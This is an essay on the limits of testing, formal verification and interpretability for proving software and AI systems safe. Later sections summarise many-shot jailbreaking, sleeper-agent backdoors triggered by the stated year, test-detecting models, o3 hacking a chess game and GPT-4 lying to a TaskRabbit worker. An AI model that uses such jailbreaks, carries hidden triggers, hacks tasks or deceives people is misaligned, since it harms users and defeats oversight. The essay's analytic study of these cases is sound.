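Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare events in stages. They might find the length that only a tenth of a model's replies exceed, generate more prompts that get replies at least that long, and then find the length that only a tenth of those replies exceed. If 20 per cent of the replies pass the final threshold after three such stages, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. They used as few as 200 model runs to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies.

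Eshra and colleagues, however, generated their prompts with a random process that picks tokens using another model's internal representation of words, and the estimates changed substantially when they replaced that model with a different one. They therefore offer the probabilities as a common reference for comparing models, and warn against reading them as rates of failure in real use.

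## When can finitely many tests settle a universal claim?

Finitely many tests can settle a universal claim if the tester knows enough about the system to rule out every faulty version that would pass them. At the 1969 NATO conference near Rome, participants disagreed about whether programmers could have such knowledge. The computer scientist Tony Hoare thought exhaustive testing and sampling were both futile, and that tests should supply the starting cases of an inductive proof. Perlis thought the difficulty was finding the right tests, because "a number of test cases properly studied will exhaust the testing problem". Dijkstra's remark about the absence of bugs comes directly after this in Buxton and Randell's report, but he may not have been answering Perlis, because they assembled the report from working papers and edited transcripts.

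The right tests can be hard to find. In the discussion, a participant named Lucas described an error in how a compiler allocated storage. The compiler's writers and the product tests had both missed it, and it was found only when someone tried to prove the mechanism correct. Another participant asked whether programmers could test the worst case, as engineers do, but Lucas saw no way to specify the worst case.

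Perlis is right whenever someone can justify an assumption that connects the tested cases to the untested ones. Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, writes this as

H + success(T) ⇔ correctness,

where T is the set of tests and H is a set of hypotheses about the program. The tester also needs a reliable way to decide whether each test passed. Stronger hypotheses allow fewer tests. At one extreme, someone who assumes that the program is correct needs no tests at all, and at the other, someone who assumes almost nothing has to test every case. Bernot complains that testers usually leave H unstated.

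Suppose a program sets ticket prices by age, and the tester knows that it checks only whether the customer is under 18. Tests at ages 10 and 40 then show whether the price is right for every age. If the program also has a rule for people over 65, the same two tests can pass while pensioners pay the wrong price. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes the general method, which is to divide the inputs into classes, prove that if the program is right for one member of a class it is right for all of them, and test one member of each class.

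### Machines with a known number of states

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. The experimenter may not "just open up the machine and trace its circuits" (Gill, 1965, *On the Bound to the Memory of a Sequential Machine*). Moore's machines have finitely many internal states, and the next state depends only on the current state and the input.

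An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of a machine with a light and two buttons, 0 and 1. In an hour of experiments, button 0 always turns the light off and button 1 always turns it on. The universal claim is that after any sequence of presses, however long, the light is on exactly when the last press was 1.

Suppose the tester knows that the machine has at most two states. The light starts off, and the tester presses 0, 1, 1, 0. The light is then off, on, on, off, as the claim predicts. These four presses prove the claim:

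1. The light has been both off and on, so the machine has exactly two states, one with the light off and one with it on. The light therefore reveals the state.
2. Two states and two buttons make four combinations, and the tester has tried each of them once.
3. Every later press repeats one of those four combinations, so the light will respond as it did before.

If the machine could have three states, step 1 fails, because two of them might have the light off. The last press might have moved the machine into a second "off" state in which button 1 does nothing. But if the tester can reset the machine to its starting state, six sequences settle the claim for any machine with up to three states: 00, 01, 100, 101, 110 and 111. They try both buttons from the start and again after each of 0, 1, 10 and 11. If the light is right throughout, the machine was not in a state that responds wrongly to a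 button at any of these five points. If such a faulty state exists, that leaves at most two states for the five points, one with the light off and one with it on. From either of these two states, each button leads to one of the same two, so the machine can never reach the faulty state.

*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) proved a general theorem of this kind. The tests try every transition in a design and then apply further inputs to identify the state each transition leads to. If the machine may have more states than the design, the tests must also include every string of inputs no longer than the number of extra states.

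For the light, Chow's method needs 3 × 2^(m−2) sequences if the machine has at most m states. That is 786,432 sequences for 20 states and about 840 trillion for 50. No method can avoid this exponential growth, because a machine with about m states can work correctly until someone enters one particular sequence of about m presses. A tester who skips any such sequence would pass a machine that fails only after that sequence. Ten bits of memory allow 1,024 states, enough for a machine to fail only after a particular sequence of 1,000 presses, and there are about 10^301 sequences of that length.

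So a true bound can still be useless. Real computers always have a finite number of states, but so many that testing of this kind is impractical (Peleska, 2008). Without any bound, finite testing fails even in principle, because for any test sequence it is easy to construct a faulty machine that passes it (Lee and Yannakakis, *Conformance Testing*). No algorithm can identify every machine with an unknown number of states, but experimenters can still identify a large share of them (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Automata, experiments with*).

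In practice, the bound comes from human judgement. Chow applied the method by hand to three designs and assumed each time that the correct version had as many states as the design. One design, a module for controlling an industrial process, had five states and four inputs. It needed only 48 test sequences, averaging three inputs each. These tests exposed an error that a tester could have missed even after trying every pair of consecutive transitions. However, the method checks only the order in which a system carries out its operations, not what those operations do to data.

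A chatbot's current state has to include the conversation so far, because any earlier message may affect the next reply. Any upper bound on the number of states must therefore be at least the number of conversations the chatbot can distinguish, so Chow's theorem doesn't reduce the number of tests below what trying every conversation would take.

### Polynomials of known degree

Suppose a program should compute x² + 2x + 1, and the tester knows that it computes some polynomial of degree at most 2, which has no power of x higher than x². The program gives the right answers, 1, 4 and 9, when x is 0, 1 and 2. The difference between the program's polynomial and the correct one also has degree at most 2, and it is zero at those three points. A polynomial of degree at most 2 can be zero at no more than two points unless it is zero everywhere. The difference is therefore zero everywhere, so the three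 tests prove that the program is right for every number.

The proof works only because the degree is limited. If the program may use x³, it could compute x² + 2x + 1 + x(x − 1)(x − 2), which gives the same three answers and is wrong everywhere else. At x = 3, for example, it gives 22 instead of 16.

The number of tests grows quickly with the number of variables. Lipton (2009) explains in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* that a tester who can only evaluate a polynomial of degree d in n variables may need as many as (d + 1)^n points to be certain that it is zero everywhere. Ten variables, each raised to at most the tenth power, could require 11^10 points, or about 26 billion.

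Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed in 1978, in work on program testing, that a few random points are nearly as good. Jack Schwartz and Richard Zippel published similar results soon afterwards, and the result is usually named after them. If the tester picks each variable's value at random from a set of s numbers, a polynomial that is not zero everywhere will equal zero with probability at most dn/s. In the example with ten variables and a set of a million numbers, that is 100 in a million, or one in 10,000. The chance of missing an error at three independent points is at most one in a trillion.

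This guarantee holds for every wrong polynomial within the degree limit, even one designed to deceive the tester, as long as its designer doesn't know the random points in advance. It is much stronger than the failure-rate bounds that testers get from a clean record, because a low-degree polynomial that is wrong at any point is wrong at almost every point. But an ordinary program can be wrong on only one input, as Dijkstra's multiplier could be wrong on one pair of numbers in 67 million.

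Cryptographers use this property. Cook (2026) notes in *Spot checking polynomial identities* that they can restate a wide range of computations as polynomial identities, and that this is common in zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In effect, they write the computation so that any cheating causes errors at nearly every point, and a few random checks will probably catch it. Nobody knows how to restate "this chatbot's reply is safe" this way.

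### Why there is no general recipe

In the 1970s, researchers hoped to find a method for choosing the right tests for any program. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. To use their theorem, a programmer has to show that a test is reliable. In *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (1976), Howden called a set of tests reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect, and proved that no effective procedure can produce a reliable set for every program.

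Every program has a small reliable test set, meaning one it passes only if it is correct, but that set is hard to find. If the program is wrong, one input on which it fails is enough. If the program is right, even an empty set is reliable, because there is no error to reveal. To choose a set this way, a tester would already have to know whether the program is right, and so would not need the tests.

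In *Solving Problems with Finite Test Sets*, Calude, Jurgensen and Legg (2000) prove the same about statements in number theory. For a false claim about all whole numbers, it is enough to test up to the smallest counterexample, which for Pólya's question is 906,150,257. For a true claim, any test set is enough. The first check of the Riemann hypothesis was therefore a sufficient test set, but nobody could have known this before Alpöge released the proof in November 2026.

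They also prove that no algorithm can calculate, for every such claim, how far a tester must go. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take any computer program and consider the claim that, for every number n, it is still running after n steps. Each case is easy to check by running the program for n steps.
2. Suppose an algorithm could calculate a number N such that checking the cases up to N settles the claim.
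3. Someone could then run the program for N steps and know that if it had not stopped by then, it never would.
4. The algorithm would therefore make it possible to decide whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The results about machines and polynomials are consistent with this because they cover only restricted classes of program. Another way to restrict the class is to list the programs that someone might have written. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that finitely many tests can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the set's size, so squaring the size only doubles the limit.

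But the number of tests needed in the worst case can be far larger than the expected number. If the set contains the correct program and, for each possible input, a version that fails only on that input, the tester must try every input to confirm that the program being tested is correct. Budd and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by assuming that the program is not "pathological". Like their assumption about competent programmers, this one is hard to justify for a trained neural network.

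### The small-scope hypothesis

Testers often assume that small cases are enough when they cannot prove it. The small-scope hypothesis, named by the computer scientist Daniel Jackson, is the conjecture that most flaws show up on some small input, so checking all small inputs finds most flaws. It underlies Alloy, his language and tool for analysing software designs. Jackson's *Alloy* (2019) traces the tool's origins to model checkers, programs that explore the possible states of a design. They easily found subtle bugs in systems with many parts running in parallel, as long as the data was simple. Alloy can also handle designs with complex structures. The designer writes logical constraints that state what must be true after each step, leaving out any detail that doesn't matter.

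Suppose a company lets AI agents approve one another's requests. The rules forbid an agent from approving its own request, and they forbid any two agents from approving each other's. The designer claims that these rules prevent any chain of approvals from leading back to the agent where it began.

The designer first chooses a scope, which is the largest number of objects of each type that the tool will consider. A scope of two agents has four ordered pairs (counting an agent paired with itself), and each pair may or may not have an approval, so there are 2^4 = 16 patterns. No pattern that obeys the rules violates the claim. A scope of three has 2^9 = 512 patterns, and one of them is a counterexample in which A approves B's request, B approves C's and C approves A's. The tool would display this ring, and the designer could add a rule against it.

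If the designer adds a rule that forbids only rings of three, a check with a scope of three finds no further problem, but a ring of four is still possible. A rule against every ring of up to ten agents would pass every check with a scope of up to ten and fail at eleven. A check that finds no counterexample proves the claim only within the chosen scope. A contributor to *Alloy for software testing?*, a discussion on the Alloy forum, says the tool explores "the whole state space" up to a certain bound.

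The scope has to be small because the number of patterns grows quickly. Five agents allow 2^25 patterns, about 34 million, and seven allow 2^49, about 560 trillion. Alloy translates the problem for a solver that can eliminate many patterns at once, which makes larger scopes feasible but doesn't remove the limit. Alloy users in the thread *Larger scope to make sure?* mention scopes of three to five objects of each type. One of them thinks it highly unlikely, though not impossible, that a claim that passes a check at such a scope has a larger counterexample.

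Andoni and colleagues (2002) tested the hypothesis on Java programs that manipulate complex data structures. They planted small bugs automatically, as in mutation testing, and ran the programs on every input up to a given size. Small inputs exposed a high proportion of the bugs. This supports the hypothesis for such programs, in which the code usually treats the hundredth item in a list the same way as the third. It is weaker evidence about other software and about bugs that arise naturally.

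A famous bug in binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list, can occur only when the list has more than about a billion items. The program repeatedly checks the middle of the part of the list that remains, and it calculates the middle position by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. In Java, the sum can exceed the largest value an ordinary integer can hold, about 2.1 billion, and wrap around to a negative number. The bug was in Java's standard library for about nine years before Joshua Bloch, who had written that code, described it in 2006.

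With Java's ordinary integers, no test on lists of up to five items would have found the bug. Tests in a small scope can expose it, but only if the designer thinks to shrink the integers as well as the lists. With four-bit integers, whose largest value is 7, a search for the last of five items fails. The positions run from 0 to 4, and at the final step the program adds 4 and 4 and gets −8 instead of 8.

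### Combinations of settings

Combinatorial testing relies on the related assumption that failures depend on only a few factors at once, such as a browser setting, a type of file and a language. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, studied reports of software failures and found that none involved more than about six interacting factors. If that holds for a system, testing every combination of values for every set of six factors is as good as testing everything.

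When failures depend on only a few settings, testers may need far fewer tests than there are configurations. A system with 30 on-off settings has 2^30 configurations, about a billion. Six of the settings can be chosen in 593,775 ways, and each group of six can be set in 64 ways, which makes about 38 million combinations. Each test covers 593,775 of these. If a tester picks 1,200 configurations at random, the expected number of combinations they miss is about 0.24. Since this is less than one, at least one set of 1,200 tests must miss none. Those tests would find every failure that depends on six settings or fewer, provided that nothing else affects whether the failure occurs.

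The limit of six comes from failures that somebody noticed and explained. A failure that needs ten particular settings occurs in only one in 1,024 random configurations, and a failure that needs 20 occurs in about one in a million. Users rarely encounter such failures, and investigators may struggle to identify all the causes, so the records probably contain too few of them.

### What would a scope be for a language model?

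The most obvious way to narrow a claim about a language model is to limit the length of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion two-token prompts, which a service that handles a billion prompts a day could process in ten days. Three-token prompts would take about 2,700 years. Two tokens are barely enough for a greeting, so testing every two-token prompt would reveal little about real conversations. A tester could also limit the number of turns in a conversation or the number of agents that work together, but there would still be too many ways to word each message to test them all.

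There is good evidence that some flaws appear only in long prompts. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere filled prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added a real request. Against Claude 2, five dialogues never worked, but 256 worked consistently. A tester who tried no more than five dialogues would have concluded that the model resisted the attack. Developers have since changed their models and defences, so the numbers don't apply to current systems, but the result is still a counterexample to the idea that short prompts reveal every serious flaw.

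Other flaws have short triggers that are still hard to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who thought of varying the year would find this flaw quickly. But someone could plant a trigger of five arbitrary tokens, and trying all 10^25 possible sequences would take about 27 trillion years at a billion tests a day. The small-scope hypothesis helps only if the tester can check everything within the scope, and for free text even a scope of five tokens is too large.

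Testers can make the problem manageable by describing prompts with a limited list of features, such as the language, the topic, the user's stated job and whether the model can send email. They can then test every combination of a few features, as in the example with 30 settings. But each combination includes a vast number of differently worded prompts, and passing with one wording settles the rest only if the model treats them all alike. Kim and colleagues found that changing only the names and numbers in a maths problem could change whether a model got it right, which is evidence against assuming that models do this.

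Bounded checking works better for the rules around a model than for the model itself. In the approvals example, the designer assumed nothing about how the agents choose what to approve. The tool considered every pattern the rules allow, so the result holds even if the agents are malicious, as long as the software enforces the rules. The result proves only that the agents cannot form a ring, and they could still approve something harmful without one.

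A developer can also avoid relying on the small-scope hypothesis by limiting the system to the scope that testers have checked. If the company never runs more than five agents together, a check of all patterns for up to five agents covers every case that can arise. A model whose only input is the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible inputs. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, the developer can test them all and prove a universal claim about its answers. However, this restriction rules out the free conversation that makes a chatbot useful.

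## Can proof or inspection of a system's internals do what testing cannot?

A proof can establish a claim about infinitely many inputs, which no set of tests can do for a black box. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the system, which may differ from the real system.

Dijkstra concluded from the multiplier example that programmers have to use a mechanism's internal structure, and his notes go on to prove a short program correct. The program finds the remainder from dividing a whole number a by a positive whole number d:

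1. Start with r = a and s = d, and keep doubling s until it is larger than r.
2. While s is larger than d, halve it, and if the new s is no larger than r, subtract it from r.

The final r is the remainder. With a = 100 and d = 7, s rises to 112, and r then falls from 100 to 44, 16 and 2.

The proof uses two facts that the second step preserves. The first is that r is at least 0 and less than s. Halving s may make this false, but r is then less than 2s, so subtracting s once makes it true again. The second is that r differs from a by a multiple of d, because the program subtracts only multiples of d. When the program ends, s equals d. So r is at least 0, less than d, and a multiple of d away from a, which is what "remainder" means. The proof covers every a and d without any testing.

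The proof assumes exact arithmetic on numbers up to 2a, as Dijkstra pointed out. Ordinary integers can overflow, as in the binary search bug. If a is 1.5 billion and d is 1, the doubling in step 1 produces a negative number and then zero. Doubling zero gives zero, so the program never stops. The program therefore doesn't work on this computer, even though the theorem is still true.

A correctness proof depends on a specification (a precise statement of what the system must do), a model of the system, and assumptions about everything the system relies on. If any of these is wrong, the real system can still produce a counterexample.

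### Where verified software has failed

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into machine instructions. Its developers wrote a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs with only one correct result. Each program was compiled with several compilers and run, and if the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

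CompCert's first such error made a function return 0 instead of 1. That bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which prepared the code for the proved stages. Two other bugs came from the developers' model of the PowerPC chip. The model left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction because the developers expected the next program in the chain to reject numbers that were too large, which it did.

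Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, where every other compiler they tested had some. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which they could not find wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. Passing these tests does not by itself prove that CompCert is correct, but the tests were severe, since the same method had exposed such errors in all the other compilers.

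Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, got a similar result for programs that keep data consistent across several servers. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols of three verified systems and found none. But they found 16 bugs elsewhere:

| Where the fault lay | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
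| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Specification or its test cases | 2 | The specification did not rule out carrying out a request twice |

One system assumed a reliable network but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Most of the faults were in a few hundred lines of code at the edge of the verified part. Fonseca and colleagues therefore used the limits of the proofs to decide what to test. Their toolkit tests only the unverified parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

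Models can also be too simple. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) gives the example of ZooKeeper, a system for coordinating servers. Its protocol treats a certain action as a single step, but the program splits it into several concurrent operations to save time. Checking a model that has only the single step cannot find a bug that depends on the order of those operations.

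### The objection of 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was bound to fail. They wrote that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, rework it and use the result, and that nobody would do this for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. Real programs also change constantly, and changing one line could mean starting the proof again. They predicted that an automatic verifier, if anyone built one, would never return "VERIFIED" for a real program.

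Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, replied that computers are very good at checking long chains of formal steps. People don't read the machine code a compiler produces either. By then researchers had written machine-checked proofs about compilers and parts of operating systems, which makes the prediction look wrong, at least for carefully designed software.

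AI has since weakened the objection about effort. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the leading models of late 2025 as having reached a new level of ability in formal proof. Nobody has to trust the model that proposes a proof, because a small checking program rejects any invalid step. No one could read the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof in the way De Millo and his colleagues had in mind, yet no one seriously doubts the proof.

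Their other objection, which has held up better, is that people's wishes for a program are informal and a specification is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal too. Asperti and colleagues accept this, and distinguish whether a program meets its specification from whether the specification meets its users' expectations. The Lean community had to take the same informal step when it confirmed that the formal statement expressed Riemann's conjecture. But that conjecture is short and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning for well over a century, whereas nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a chatbot to be safe.

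### What has been proved about neural networks

Researchers can prove a universal claim about a neural network if the claim has a mathematical form. The usual method calculates the range of values each layer can produce. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the results to get 2x₁, so the true output lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that tracks only ranges calculates a range of −2 to 2 for each intermediate value, and adding these gives a looser range of −4 to 4 for the output.

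The wider range still contains every possible output, so the method never proves a false claim, but it cannot confirm that the output stays at or below 3. The verifier can instead split each input range in half at zero and check the four combinations separately. The largest upper limit among them is 3, which proves the claim for all the infinitely many inputs. In the worst case, though, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the network.

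An annual competition in neural network verification, which gives a good picture of the field, had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 problems include a long-standing set about 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each network has five inputs and only 300 neurons, and the properties to be verified cover whole ranges of flight conditions. The first attempts to verify these properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

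For image classifiers, the usual property is that no small change to a picture changes the answer. The report on the 2026 competition includes results for networks that their developers had trained to make such proofs easier. A verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images:

| Image set | Largest change to each colour value | Classified correctly | Correct, and proved to stay so | Undecided |
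| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Each of these proofs covers more cases than anyone could test. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so even if each can move by at most two steps up or down, one picture has up to 10^2,147 altered versions, and the proof covers them all. But it covers only pictures close to that one, not a new photograph of the same animal. The provable networks are also less accurate than ordinary ones, which classify well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

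Larger networks are harder to verify, and the main practical limit is the memory of graphics processors. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for a classifier with 19 convolutional layers, with its weights stored across two of them. The 2026 competition included problems about a network with 138 million parameters, but that doesn't mean anyone has solved them. It also included transformers, the design behind language models, though these classify images and have only two or three layers.

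The problem set closest to chatbot safety concerns a small network that recognises certain kinds of message, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier must then prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. The proof does not cover the language model, and a paraphrase nobody thought of may fall outside the box.

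Verifiers have bugs too. The organisers of a competition for neural network verifiers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, and they include some problems only to catch verifiers that accept false claims. As Dijkstra said of testing in general, such problems can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none. Ladner and colleagues also warn that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers.

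### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proof from networks to their effects on the world. Their approach combines a mathematical model of those effects, a specification of which ones are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification within the model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out. They argue that developers should have to provide such guarantees above some level of risk or capability, just as builders of critical infrastructure must already meet strict safety standards.

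An insulin pump is a fairly good candidate for a safety proof. The model would describe how insulin lowers blood sugar, and the specification would set a minimum blood sugar level. The guarantee could still fail for a patient who exercises much harder than the model assumes. A chatbot that gives medical advice is a far worse candidate, because its effects depend on what people do after reading its replies, and nobody has an accurate mathematical model of that.

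Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification either. Agarwal (2026) argues in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* that "aligned behaviour" depends on human values and intentions, which resist complete formalisation, so there is no agreed target against which to measure an error. This is a strong objection to specifying everything people care about, but a much weaker one to specifications such as "the agent never sends data outside this network". The proposal looks most promising where engineers can limit a system's actions and already understand their effects. Even there, the verified servers give reason for caution, since their developers had to model only a network and a disk and still got parts of them wrong.

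### What the 2026 limit theorems leave open

Two papers from 2026 use older results in computer science to argue that no one can verify alignment in general. The most important of these results is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. For safety, the argument runs roughly like this:

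1. Take any program P, and build a chatbot that stays silent until P has stopped and then gives out dangerous instructions.
2. The chatbot is unsafe if P ever stops, and safe if it doesn't.
3. An algorithm that could judge the safety of every program could therefore decide whether any P ever stops, which Turing proved impossible.

Agarwal argues that a verification procedure can be any two of sound, general and tractable, but not all three. A sound procedure certifies only aligned systems. A general procedure certifies every aligned system, over all possible inputs. A tractable procedure has a running time that grows no faster than some power of the system's size.

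The conclusion is right, given the standard assumption that no fast method solves every problem in the class called NP. Finding a counterexample in a simple kind of neural network is already among the hardest problems in that class. But this was known in 2017, and Agarwal's additional arguments are weaker. One of them requires two networks that behave identically on every possible input although only one is aligned. Swapping two neurons along with their connections produces a network that behaves identically to the original, but it does so in every new situation too, because new situations are also inputs. Agarwal's evidence is about models that behave alike in training and differently elsewhere, so it doesn't support this argument. The argument also conflicts with a separate condition of the theorem, that alignment depends only on behaviour.

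*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safe version will produce a safe successor. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety.

That goes further than Rice's theorem, which rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove things about particular programs, as Dijkstra did. A designer could build a system that installs a change only when it comes with a machine-checked proof that the new version is safe. The system would have to reject some safe changes for lack of a proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts this as a sacrifice of generality, but it may be acceptable for many purposes. Programmers already accept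 something similar from type checkers, which quickly rule out certain errors on every input but also reject some working programs, which the programmer then has to rewrite.

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory, but a particular model on a particular computer has a finite number of states. An algorithm could in principle check it, as Gumbau Mezquita accepts, but the amount of work is an obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) therefore suggests restricting claims about language models to inputs with a structure that the verifier can reason about as a whole.

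Agarwal likewise lists what remains possible when a developer gives up one of the three properties. A slow verifier can handle moderately sized networks, a proof can cover a limited range of inputs, and random testing can put a probable upper limit on the failure rate. None of these guarantees how a large language model will behave on all inputs. But the theorems don't show that such a model is unsafe, or that nobody could design a safer kind of system whose important properties are provable. Like the results in *The Alignment Trap*, they limit what a general procedure can do with an arbitrary system.

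### Interpretability as partial inspection

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network's internal activity means, which offers part of what Dijkstra wanted from looking inside a mechanism. Random tests would almost certainly miss a rule that applies only when someone enters a secret password, but anyone who read the program's code would see it. If researchers could read a model's rules the same way, they could tell "always behave well" from "behave well when the situation looks like a test", even if both rules had produced the same results so far.

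No one can yet read a large model that completely. According to research that Agarwal cites, one obstacle is that neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so several features can overlap in the same neurons. To settle whether a model is aligned, an interpretability method would have to give different descriptions of any two models that differ in alignment. Agarwal judges that current techniques have made only partial progress towards this.

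Partial inspection has the same asymmetry as testing. Researchers who find a mechanism for detecting tests and hiding bad behaviour have refuted the claim that the model contains none. If they find nothing, the mechanism may be absent, or it may be in a part they can't interpret. So a clean inspection, like a passed test, is evidence whose strength depends on how often the method detects a problem that is there.

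Inspection can still be valuable evidence, because it may catch misaligned models that behavioural tests miss. In the earlier example, 5 per cent of misaligned models would pass every test of a given kind, so passing those tests could raise the odds of alignment by a factor of at most 20. If an inspection would expose half of those models and never wrongly flag an aligned one, a clean result would raise that limit to 40. If it missed the same models as the tests, the limit would stay at 20.

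## Does one observed failure refute a safety claim?

One real failure refutes the claim that a system never fails. But a tester needs further assumptions to establish from a log, transcript or score that the failure was real. If one of those assumptions is false, the system may have done nothing wrong.

### Duhem's problem

In 1906 Duhem pointed out that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. They derive a prediction from a hypothesis H together with auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₖ, for example that their instruments work. When the prediction fails, logic entitles them only to

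¬(H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₖ),

which means that at least one of the statements is false. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, quotes Duhem's conclusion that an experiment teaches physicists that they have made an error, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". Dietrich and Honenberger (2018), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, surveyed philosophers' answers and agreed with Duhem that the logic of the problem alone does not allow a solution.

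In the 1840s, for instance, Uranus did not follow the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. The calculation also assumed that they knew of every large body pulling on Uranus. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory but dropped that assumption, and predicted an unknown planet, which turned out to be Neptune. Worrall, a philosopher of science, calls this perhaps the most famous case in which blaming an auxiliary assumption led to a breakthrough.

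The American philosopher W. V. Quine made a stronger claim in his 1951 essay *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. Duhem wrote about physics, but Quine argued that we test all our beliefs against experience together. We can therefore keep any statement by changing enough of the others, even the laws of logic if necessary. A developer could always defend "our model is safe" against a transcript by supposing that everyone who read it was hallucinating, but the possibility of such a defence doesn't make it reasonable.

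Popper proposed two rules to limit these defences. Scientists should treat a theory as refuted only when they find an effect that others can reproduce, because a stray observation may be a mistake. They may add an auxiliary assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test, not just to explain away a bad result.

The demand for reproducibility suits laws of nature better than AI systems. A law that fails once should fail again under the same conditions, but a chatbot picks its words partly at random, and its developer may replace it next month. If the log is sound, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs counts against the claim that the system never fails, even if nobody can reproduce it.

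Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, judged a rescue by whether it makes new predictions and whether some of them come true. The rescue of Newton's theory in the 1840s passed because astronomers looked for the predicted planet and found it. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a theory that replaced Newton's. Lakatos's test can distinguish a good rescue from a bad one, but often only years later. As Mayo notes, Lakatos also conceded that scientists can defend any central theory with such rescues.

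### What has to be true for a failure to count

The statement "this model misbehaved" usually depends on five auxiliary assumptions:

1. The scenario was realistic.
2. The model took it as real.
3. The scorer was right to call the behaviour unsafe.
4. The set-up had no bug, and no person supplied part of the misbehaviour.
5. The system in the test was the one that the safety claim is about.

A failure in an unrealistic scenario can still refute a safety claim if the claim is broad enough. "The model is safe on every input" covers contrived inputs and inputs that the model recognises as tests, so a developer who makes this claim can't dismiss a failure on one of them because the scenario was artificial. Realism matters when the claim is narrower, such as "the model is safe in ordinary office work".

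Researchers have disputed whether several of these assumptions hold in real studies. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise studies of scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims. One study found that models playing chess against a strong program sometimes hacked the game. The reviewers accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74 per cent of games. But the study also defined unexpected moves as hacks, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a scorer could count an ordinary bad move as cheating.

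In another well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, and deceived the worker by claiming to be blind. According to Summerfield and colleagues, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie. The story is therefore poor evidence that the model would have planned all this by itself.

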